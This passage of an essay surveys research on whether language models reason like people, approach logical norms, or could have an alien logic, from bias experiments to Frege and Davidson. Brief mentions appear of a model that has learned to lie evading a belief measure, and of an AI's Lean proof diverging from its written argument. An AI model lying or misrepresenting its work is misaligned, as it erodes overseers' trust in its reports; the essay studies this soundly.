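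Removing the content-sensitive heads was likely to weaken the match with people, because human answers depended on whether the question was about coffee or stew, and those heads respond to that difference. They also tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage may spread further, and removing them reduced the model's accuracy as well. The result for the abstraction-sensitive heads is harder to dismiss. Those heads tracked the relation between Ali and the painting, but they contributed little to the models' resemblance to people.

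### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used an earlier experiment that followed people step by step as they learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". People saw a few coloured shapes at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answer. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same colour as another object in the set". Loo and colleagues tested models on all 112 rules, with the shapes described in words.

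Until then, the best account of how people learn such rules was a program that starts with logical concepts like "and", "or" and "not". It combines them into possible rules and uses the laws of probability to update its confidence in each. A language model has no such concepts built in, so if it predicted people's answers better than the program did, that would suggest human-like reasoning about rules doesn't need a built-in logic.

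Loo and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on some of the human answers and tested it on new sequences of shapes. Its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how many people called each object wudsy, more than the logical program did. On many rules, its accuracy also fell at the same points as people's, for instance when a new example ruled out the most promising guess so far. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it learned the rules better but its probabilities accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so the close match was not just a result of getting the rules right.

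The match came partly from training on human answers, though. In an earlier study, GPT-4 without such training explained only about 42% of the variation. But the logical program was also fitted to human data. Gemma also matched people just as well on twenty rules that Loo and colleagues left out of its training, as long as other rules in the training contained the same logical components.

The models had most trouble with rules that compare an object with the rest of its set. Gemma never did better than chance on "the same colour as another object", which people did learn. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, it gave no correct final version for any of the 78 rules of this harder kind. It usually combined features of the examples it had seen, such as "large or blue". People may do something similar, but earlier attempts to have them describe their rules produced only vague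 answers. As Loo and colleagues point out, learners who are equally accurate haven't necessarily solved the task in the same way.

### Biases copied from the page

A model might also share a human bias simply because it has read about it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both older models. In one experiment, they told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference is no evidence that people like Tenits better, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. GPT-4o still concluded every time that people liked Tenits better, and both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

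Other experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose a bet on a coin toss either wins $6 or loses $4. The average gain is $1, but someone who weighs each dollar lost as much as λ dollars gained will accept only if 6 is greater than 4λ, so λ must be below 1.5. With no added text, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, close to neutral. Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave it the abstract of a research paper that treats loss aversion as a bias and puts the human λ at 1.96. The model's λ rose to 1.79, high enough to turn down the bet. With the abstract of a paper that found almost no loss aversion in people, its λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction, but much less.

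The models also gave too much credit to weak evidence. They copied the behaviour of people in a fictitious experiment as readily when it had 43 participants as when it had 10,583.

One weakness of the experiment with the abstracts is that the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. A model that had just read about loss-averse people could reasonably take this as a request to answer as they would. All of these experiments also put the human behaviour in the prompt. They therefore show that a model can copy a bias it has just read about, but they don't show that its other biases came from its training text in the same way.

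A model can copy a human bias without having whatever causes it in people. Some psychologists explain human biases as ways of coping with limited time or memory. A bias with that cause should get worse under time pressure, and reading about people who don't have it shouldn't make it disappear. Qwen's bias changed with the text it read, with a λ of 1.74 after a description of loss-averse people and about 0.94 after a description of people who sought gains. Predicting a copied bias requires knowing what the model has read, and knowledge of human psychology may be of little help. People also copy each other, though, so copying isn't in itself a non-human way to form a preference.

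Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. Models may have learned them from the faulty arguments that people write, or they may have learned independently that believable statements are usually true, which helps them predict text just as it helps people in familiar situations. In the second case, models would have the same bias as people because both had adapted to the same world, not because models had copied it. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text to see whether the effect still appears.

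### Matching answers and matching processes

The main objection to this view is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might ask. Blockhead could reproduce every human mistake about stew and stoves without reasoning about either. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this example to explain what Block called "psychologism", the position that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as on how it behaves.

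Studdiford and Lupyan reply that they also identified the parts of the models that produced the match, so they didn't rely on behaviour alone. They add that the human errors were consistent and predictable, which makes it hard to dismiss them as slips by people who really reason abstractly. This answers critics who treat inconsistency as proof that only models match patterns. But it doesn't establish that people and models use the same process, because the ablations were all in models, and the conclusion about people rests on how similar their answers were to the models' answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that people can step back, notice that turning around doesn't move a painting, and correct themselves.

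"Pattern matching" is also a loose description of a process. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, so what matters is which kinds of pattern a system uses. For example, the fact that a chess master and a spam filter both match patterns doesn't imply that they think alike.

It would count against the view if a human bias grew under time pressure or memory load, while the model's version of it changed only with the wording of the prompt. It would also count against the view if researchers kept finding new problems that people find easy and models find hard, like the rule about objects of the same colour. A third result against it would be that models resemble people less as they improve, and Studdiford and Lupyan found some evidence of this. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the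 study's questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, but both matched people less well than weaker models did because they avoided common human mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns, but have learned patterns that suit the task better. They admit that they couldn't inspect the strongest models to find out. One of their results suggests that a model can resemble people even when it doesn't make the same mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that more people got wrong.

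## The case that models are approaching the norms of logic and probability

On a third view, models in general are moving away from common human mistakes, as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did. As they improve, they come closer to the principles of logic and probability by which people already judge their own reasoning. A good model would then differ from people, who often break these principles, but its logic would not be alien, because people worked the principles out. The models' low guesses in the beauty contest also fit this view, since they were nearer to the equilibrium than people's guesses.

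### Two causes of one effect

Some of the evidence comes from judgements about causes. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and never for any other reason. Each fault has a probability of 0.1, and neither makes the other more likely. Over 100 typical mornings, the battery is flat on ten and the tank is empty on ten, with both faults on one of those mornings, so the car fails on 19. If it fails today, the probability of a flat battery is

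0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

Then the driver sees that the tank is empty. The empty tank fully accounts for the failure, so the failure is no longer evidence about the battery, and the probability of a flat battery returns to 0.1. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

People tend to explain away too weakly. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than twenty models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The questions were about two causes of one effect, in stories about the economy, the weather and society. The researchers measured explaining away as how much lower the judged probability of one cause was when the effect had occurred with the other cause present than when it had occurred with the other cause absent. In the car example the right difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because with fuel in the tank only the battery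 can be at fault. The students' difference was about 0.1, and most models' was much larger.

The students also let the presence of one cause change their estimate of how likely the other was when they knew nothing about the effect. This is a mistake if the causes are independent, as the experimenters intended, and most of the models avoided it.

The students were not necessarily irrational, though. The stories gave no probabilities, so no question had a single correct answer, and the students were not told to ignore causes that the stories left out. Suppose that other faults, such as a broken starter motor, stop the car on 40% of mornings. If the car fails with fuel in the tank, the probability of a flat battery is now only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.22. With an empty tank it is still 0.1. The difference is only about 0.12, so a perfect reasoner who allowed for other faults could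 give answers much like the students'.

Dettki and colleagues found signs that people do allow for causes that a problem doesn't mention. They fitted a simple probabilistic model to the answers of each student and language model, and it gave unmentioned causes more weight for the students than for most of the language models. They warn that the language models' stricter reading may fail in real situations, where uncertainty is unavoidable. A doctor who considered only the two diseases named in a referral letter would correctly judge one less likely after finding the other, but would sometimes miss a third disease.

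Another test is whether models ignore irrelevant text, as the laws of probability require. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements changed little when the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated sentences or replaced meaningful names with random strings of characters. In many other models the padding weakened explaining away, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

### Mistakes that newer models no longer make

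In 2023, GPT-4 still failed the Linda problem in some runs. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) repeated classic tests of cognitive bias on the latest commercial models and found that these models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported.

The best models' scores on syllogisms are also close to perfect. Six of the fourteen models that Poddar and colleagues tested judged more than 95% of 160 syllogisms correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Whether a conclusion's believability matched its validity changed the accuracy of the top four models by less than two percentage points. Many of the syllogisms used invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons", so the models can't have relied on knowledge of the subject for those. They may have learned which forms are valid, since there are few enough for textbooks to list, but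 logic students learn them the same way.

At the other end, the gap between the two kinds of syllogism was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. This probably reflects the model's tendency to call syllogisms invalid rather than an extreme content effect. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left few believable ones. By their totals, a model that called every syllogism invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 where belief and logic agreed, and on 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. That is a gap of 52 points, regardless of whether the conclusions were believable to the model. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this pattern, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The near-perfect scores of the best models are therefore firmer evidence than the apparent decline in bias from weak models to strong ones.

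Poddar and colleagues also compared the models' answers about validity with a second answer key, for believability, and report that the best models did no better than chance at judging believability. But the models were never asked about believability, and a model that ignores it when judging validity, as it should, will match that key only about half the time.

Older models did worse on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. The best order is above average demand if each sale brings a large profit, and below it if the profit is small. People stay too close to the average. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same error in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. GPT-4's orders missed the best quantity by up to 70% more than people's did, and such errors persisted when the prompt included the formula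 for the best order. GPT-4o came close to the best quantity. Liu and colleagues call this a "paradox of intelligence" because they regard GPT-4 as the more sophisticated of the two. But GPT-4o is the later model, so the result is compatible with biases fading over time.

### Familiar puzzles in disguise

A good score on a classic test may show only that the test was in the model's training data. Avena and colleagues consider this possibility, and their other results support it. They tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 problems where intuition tends to mislead. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems. When they disguised well-known paradoxes while keeping the mathematics the same, performance fell by more than 20% on average.

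One of their problems changes the Monty Hall game so that the usual answer, to switch doors, is wrong. Behind three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep" that a billionaire will pay a great deal to get back. The contestant wants the golden sheep, but the host doesn't know it is special. After the contestant picks a door, the host picks at random among the other doors that hide a sheep, opens it and reveals the ordinary one. The contestant must then decide whether to switch.

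The host revealed the ordinary sheep, so the contestant must have picked either the golden sheep or the car. If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car, and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

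This is strong evidence that those models relied on a remembered solution, but it isn't evidence of a non-human logic, because a person who half remembers the Monty Hall problem could easily give the same answer. The 59% average also includes models that answered without written reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on problems the researchers picked because they mislead people. The disguises were also imperfect, since some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle.

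Another result is harder to reconcile with the view that models now follow the norms. When the prompt included a wrong answer with a plausible justification, taken from another model's mistake, accuracy fell by 34% on average, and every model got worse. People also give in to bad advice, but a reasoner that had adopted the norms would check the argument and reject it, whatever the user's opinion.

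### Choices without a right answer

Questions about preferences show a different trend. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine having received $1,000 and then choosing between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. They also asked people to imagine having received $2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most took the gamble. In both cases, the safe option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal chances. Either choice is reasonable by itself, but choosing differently in the two cases violates expected utility theory, the usual norm for decisions under risk.

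Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked several generations of models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The newer and larger models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. But their answers to the preference questions were more like people's. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

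Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistical facts that correct beliefs depend on. They didn't test this explanation, and the models they studied are now several generations old. If the pattern still holds, a model could get better at estimating probabilities while becoming more human in how it uses them, so "approaching the norms" is too simple a description. Expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent with one another, so a model could reason well by its standard and still have bad aims.

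### Proofs that a computer has checked

Open problems in mathematics avoid the difficulty with familiar tests, because their solutions can't be in the training text. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches with a position for each, and at least one of them must be in its named position. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the switches. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

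*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n), apart from a much smaller factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the exponent falls below cn once the puzzle is large enough. The result has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules.

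In December, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. It concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed a rule that maps no such part into itself.

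Both results have proofs in Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of a formal logic. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Claude's proof passed three separate proof checkers and uses only three standard axioms. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. This matters because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider confirmed that the statement in Lean is the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

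If the models had used rules of inference that mathematicians reject, the proofs would have failed. The results therefore obey a logic that people can write down and have been able to work with. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called the first version of OpenAI's proof completely unreadable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). He and his colleagues helped produce a clearer version before its release, and within days two other researchers had posted simpler proofs.

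But Lean checks a proof without regard to how it was found, so it would accept the same proof from a program that had tried every possible sequence of symbols. It also doesn't check the written version that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the formal proof that Lean had accepted, and found that the two arguments did not correspond. An AI system can change the argument when it translates a proof into Lean, so a successful check doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

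### Different routes to a right answer

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared how people and AI systems present mathematics. The study covers AI accounts of eleven problems and 58 human papers on the same problems. It uses statistical models to score each text on six features, mostly from its words and phrases. Compared with the human papers, the AI accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and on connecting different fields, and less on methods, on assumptions and limits, and on questions for later research. These differences were about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among human papers on a problem. Ding found no clear difference in how general the texts were.

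These are differences between published texts, as Ding acknowledges, and people helped write some of the AI ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of Ding's sources, says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The comparison is also uneven. The human papers were about problems that AI systems later reported solving or advancing, which means many of them addressed questions that were still open. Naturally, they claimed to have settled less and raised more questions.

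Puzzles with several right answers allow a more direct comparison between people and models, because a shared norm doesn't determine which answer to choose. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave such puzzles to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The puzzles included Sudoku, mazes and arithmetic, and were easy enough for both groups to solve reliably. The researchers scored the variety of correct answers from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when all the solutions are equally common. People averaged 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. On Sudoku, GPT scored 0.02, which means it made almost the same choice every time.

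Part of this gap may come from comparing many people with many runs of a single model. One person who solved the same Sudoku a hundred times might also keep choosing the same square. But this can't explain why the models resembled one another more than they resembled people, or why models and people found different types of puzzle hard. Wang and colleagues estimated difficulty from how long people took and how much reasoning the models generated. Arithmetic was the hardest type of puzzle for people and the easiest for all three models, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Within each type, however, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to require more reasoning from the models.

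## Whether a wholly different logic is possible

The comparisons so far scored people and models by the same norms. A model that fails the card problem breaks the same rule as a student who fails it, even if their mistakes look very different. The phrase "alien logic" suggests a stronger difference, where a system has its own norms and our valid arguments might be mistakes under them. Some philosophers doubt that this idea makes sense, for reasons that long predate language models.

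### Frege's logical aliens

In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. Such a being might accept both that a sheet of paper is red and that it is not. Frege was arguing against philosophers who took the laws of logic to describe how human minds work. Those philosophers would have to say that one set of laws holds for these beings and another for us. Frege called the beings' condition "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". He held that the laws of logic prescribe how anyone must think to reach the truth, so beings who contradict them are wrong.

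A mad thinker is still a thinker, but Frege also wrote that people who discard such a law may end up abandoning judgement altogether. Scholars disagree about whether he meant that the aliens reason terribly or that they don't reason at all, just as someone who pushes chess pieces around at random isn't playing chess. Phenomenological Reviews' *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien* describes how the philosopher James Conant finds the second, more radical idea in Frege, Wittgenstein and Putnam. On this view, some laws of logic are part of what makes anything a thought, so nothing that ignores them counts as thought.

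Taken strictly, this argument proves too much, because it implies that anyone who commits a fallacy stops thinking for as long as it lasts. A milder version requires only that a thinker recognise the authority of the rules. A chess player who moves a knight wrongly is still playing chess if she takes the move back when someone points it out. Models often accept corrections too, but Avena and colleagues found that a wrong answer in the prompt can sway them just as a right one can, so accepting a correction doesn't show much grasp of the rules.

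A being could also reject one law and keep the rest. Bueno (2023), in *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?*, examines several conceptions of logical aliens, some more radical than others. Mathematics already has a mild kind. Intuitionists do not accept the general rule that either a statement or its negation is true. Suppose someone asks whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Take √2 to the power √2. If that is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again, and the result is

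(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2,

which is rational. Most mathematicians accept this proof. An intuitionist objects that it doesn't establish which of the two examples works. The two sides use different rules of inference, but they follow each other's arguments perfectly well because they share almost everything else. What the philosophers doubt is a *wholly* different logic.

### Davidson's argument

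The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show that nobody could ever find a wholly different logic. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) attacked the idea that truth could be relative to a conceptual scheme, a framework by which a mind organises its experience. The attack draws on his account of how anyone could come to understand a completely unknown language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry *Donald Davidson*.

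In an example from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker call "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "There's a rabbit", but it could also mean "There's a fox" if the speaker mistakes rabbits for foxes. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the linguist knows neither. To work out the meaning, she assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place, unless she has reason to think otherwise.

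A translator of an unknown language also has to assume that the speaker's logic is like her own. Suppose he joins sentences with the word "blik", and she guesses that it means "and". Then he accepts "rain blik wind" while denying "rain". She could conclude that he defies the laws of logic, but it is more likely that "blik" means "or". "And" is a good translation only if he reasons with "blik" as we reason with "and". Apparent evidence of an alien logic therefore tends to be evidence of a bad translation.

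Davidson calls these assumptions the principle of charity, and the linguist can't begin without them. He argues that an interpreter has grounds for thinking a speaker means or believes anything only if she finds him largely consistent and largely right. He concludes that nobody could discover a speaker who had beliefs but shared none of our logic, because any evidence for the beliefs would also be evidence that he shared some of it.

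The word "largely" matters here because charity allows any number of errors, as long as enough of what surrounds them makes sense. Most people, for example, judge the feminist bank clerk more likely than the bank clerk, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that a rational creature needs to make only some of the inferences that logic allows, and that creatures may differ in which inferences they find easy. Wang and colleagues observed that arithmetic puzzles were easiest for models and mazes hardest, and such models might differ from people in this way. Most of the evidence that models reason unlike people concerns differences of this kind, and Davidson's argument doesn't count against them.

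### Unreadable is not the same as mindless

A more serious objection is that an alien logic might exist even if we could never discover it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined beings as far above him in mental ability as he is above people with a permanent mental age of nine. Such beings might think of things we never could, and we would be foolish to infer that they weren't thinking. Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, by which he meant the view that we could conceive of whatever exists. *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) replies that Nagel made no convincing case against that view, and that there is reason not to count Davidson as an idealist anyway.

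Nagel's example shows that something can be unreadable to us without being mindless, but it is less clear that it shows anything about logic. An adult who does calculus in front of a nine-year-old uses more concepts and longer arguments than the child can follow, but the child's own logic still works for each small step. OpenAI's first proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis was unreadable in this sense until people rewrote it.

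Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make two further replies with AI in mind. The first is that we might recognise a system's activity as intelligent, and as guided by beliefs and desires, yet have no categories that match the system's own. That seems right, but to recognise beliefs and desires at all we must already have found the activity fairly rational, so the system would have strange concepts but a familiar logic. The second reply, to which they give more weight, is that an AI system's states might have meaning without being beliefs or desires, in which case Davidson's method would not apply. This reply is more fundamental because it denies that a mind must have beliefs. However, it fits poorly with the rest of their book, which argues that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

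Language models pose almost the opposite problem to the linguist's. They write in our own languages, and much of what they write is true and consistent, so charitable interpretation is immediately successful, perhaps too easily. The linguist can see the rabbit that makes the speaker call out, and *Conceptual schemes*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Davidson thought such causes help to settle what a belief is about. A model trained only on text may write "There's a rabbit" because people have written it. An interpreter who finds sensible beliefs in that text may be finding the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data.

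### Strange concepts and familiar rules

A difference in concepts can matter a great deal even when the rules of inference are the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. Something is grue if it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. "All emeralds are grue, this is an emerald, so this is grue" is as valid as the same argument about green. But every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Two people who generalize from these emeralds, one using "green" and the other "grue", will agree about every emerald they see until that date. The first will expect emeralds first seen after it to be green, and the second will expect them to be blue.

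Cappelen and Dever think AI systems could have concepts with no human counterpart, which they call alien content. Suppose people in some town are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic and other data, and identifies a decisive factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be a disease nobody has named yet, or it may fit none of our categories, so that we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever call the chapter speculative, and their evidence from existing models is thin. It is mainly that parts of an old model respond to odd mixtures of topics, and they don't claim this proves anything.

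Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with an alien concept. We could look for a concept of our own that does a similar job, much as "I am in pain" conveys roughly what "ouch" expresses without meaning the same thing. Or we could adopt the alien concept. If the machine flashes a red light at certain things, we could call those things "gloobish". But if "gloobish" only means "whatever makes the light flash", we have a label for the concept but don't understand it. To acquire the concept, we would have to stand in the right relation to the machine's use of it, and they admit that nobody knows what that relation is.

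This matters for explaining AI decisions because, as they point out, European law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them. Most work on explaining AI assumes that a system's outputs mean what the same words would mean from a person. If "Lucie is high risk" means something else when a system produces it, an explanation in ordinary words may be fluent but wrong.

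Cappelen and Dever's example for existential risk is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Nobody can give that instruction to a system that has no concept of harm. They infer that we must settle whether AI content is alien before we can think about aligning AI systems' goals with ours. This seems too strong. Engineers can test what a system does without settling what its words mean, and a model trained on human text has seen "harm" in more contexts than any person has. A more plausible worry is that a system has a grue-like concept of harm, which would match ours in every case anyone had tested but differ from it in some untested case.

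Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, reserves the term "alien" for languages that differ in structure, which excludes grue-like words because they are still ordinary predicates. An alien language might have sentences without names or predicates, or something like descriptive sentences that lack truth conditions, so that no state of the world would make them true or false. He warns that appearances can mislead. If "Socrates Plato" were a complete sentence in some language but meant that Socrates is Plato, only the grammar would be odd. A model's English could also look familiar but have a different structure underneath, if the model processes language very differently from people. Eklund treats this as speculation, and says it may be most reasonable to think that the model's sentences mean what ours do. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that AI systems developed for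 themselves.

A language can have an alien structure without having an alien logic. Eklund describes a language devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo, in which each string of symbols picks out a set of possible situations, much as coordinates pick out a place. It has no names or predicates, so nobody could state the argument about emeralds in it as we do. But string B still follows from string A if every situation that fits A also fits B, which is the ordinary definition of a valid argument. Only a language without truth conditions would escape this definition, and something else would then have to make its inferences correct. Eklund mentions provability as one substitute for truth, which is close to what intuitionists already use.

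Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, but he offers no example he considers indisputable. He asks why they would not be possible and rejects the arguments against them. For instance, he notes that Davidson held that every sentence needs a predicate, apparently based only on the languages we know. This criticism of Davidson is fair, but it is not evidence that any AI system has an alien language.

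### Bad reasoning or no reasoning

When a model does something baffling, we can call it irrational or look for an explanation that doesn't involve reasons. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) compares this choice to one social scientists face when studying the strange practices of other cultures. Browning and Theunissen argue that pragmatic approaches from the social sciences, which allow for several kinds of explanation, can help us decide when behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

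In a famous case from social science, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that the Azande of central Africa believed witchcraft passed from father to son. Proof that one man was a witch should therefore have convicted his whole clan, since its members were related through the male line. The Azande understood this argument but did not accept its conclusion. One could call that a contradiction or a different logic. The philosopher Peter Winch thought the mistake was the European's, for pressing Zande beliefs into a theory that the Azande had no interest in. Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on the Azande's reasons, is that a custom that convicted everybody would not have lasted.

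Bard's answer to the stamp problem, in which it correctly explained why two letters needed turning over and then named only one, also has several possible explanations. Bard may have contradicted itself, or it may have meant something else by its answer. It may also have drawn an unlikely token, which would be a slip rather than a piece of reasoning. Showing a model the flaw in its argument might help if it reasoned badly, but lowering the temperature would help more if sampling caused the error. Some failures on the ARC-AGI-3 games looked like an inability to learn from experience until OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

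We can always explain a model's output without citing reasons, because everything a model writes results from multiplying numbers. Presumably everything people say results from neurons firing, too. Cappelen and Dever give the example of Alex, who says she is going to get some pizza. We can predict what she will bring back from the kitchen if we know what she wants, but trying to predict it by modelling her brain in physical detail would be hopeless. Explaining a model by its reasons is worthwhile if it helps us predict what the model will do next, and it works badly for Bard's answer.

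### What it takes for a model to contradict itself

Before calling a model irrational, one might ask whether norms of rationality apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the irrational from the arational. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, while a toaster is arational because it has no beliefs that could conflict.

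Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that representing something is not enough for believing it. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if it is false, but if she believes it, the belief is defective for that reason alone. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, whereas pretraining sets the standard of predicting the training text. A false but simple picture of the world would fully meet the pretraining standard if it predicted the text well. The researchers conclude that models with only this training are generally arational.

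Further training can change that. If human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the purpose of the model's states, and contradictions among them then count as faults. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may differ from what is true. Automatic checks come closer to rewarding truth itself in mathematics and code.

One difficulty with Hofweber and colleagues' account is that it makes belief depend on a model's history. Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by accident. Eklund uses the example against theories on which thought requires an evolutionary past, because Swampman seems to think as well as anyone. Likewise, two models with identical parameters would give the same answers with the same probabilities, but on Hofweber and colleagues' account only the one trained for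 truth might have beliefs. Davidson's interpreter, who relies on speakers' behavior and surroundings, would have trouble telling the two models apart.

If a model does have beliefs, one can measure how strong they are. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking whether a statement p is the case and comparing the probability of all the ways of saying yes, as(p), with that of all the ways of saying no, ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is

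cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and it assigns 64% probability to forms of "yes", 16% to forms of "no", and the rest to evasions. Leaving out the evasions, its credence that the Nile is longer is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. We then ask whether the Nile is *not* longer, and it assigns 30% to "yes" and 45% to "no", a credence of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. The two credences add up to 1.2, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

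The philosopher James Joyce explained why such incoherence is a fault in anything that aims at truth. Suppose each credence is scored by its squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1, a false one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The model's credences of 0.8 and 0.4 score 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if the Nile is longer and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if it isn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, would score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are closer to the truth whichever river is longer. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

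The definition measures the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it fails for a model that has learned to lie, a limit that matters for safety. They also doubt that norms for changing one's mind apply to models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This doubt is weaker now, because a model that runs a program and reads the result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the hidden-rule puzzle, has something much more like evidence than a model that only answers questions.

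Even when norms of coherence apply, a model's contradictions are hard to interpret. Models learn from text that is full of contradictions, whereas the world people learn from contains none, so a model that contradicts itself may be reasoning badly or predicting text accurately. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenters control. In their own related experiments, the models' probabilities tracked how inconsistent the training text was. They take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on the models, but a model that had only learned its text well would show the same pattern.

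## What it means that the same question gets different answers

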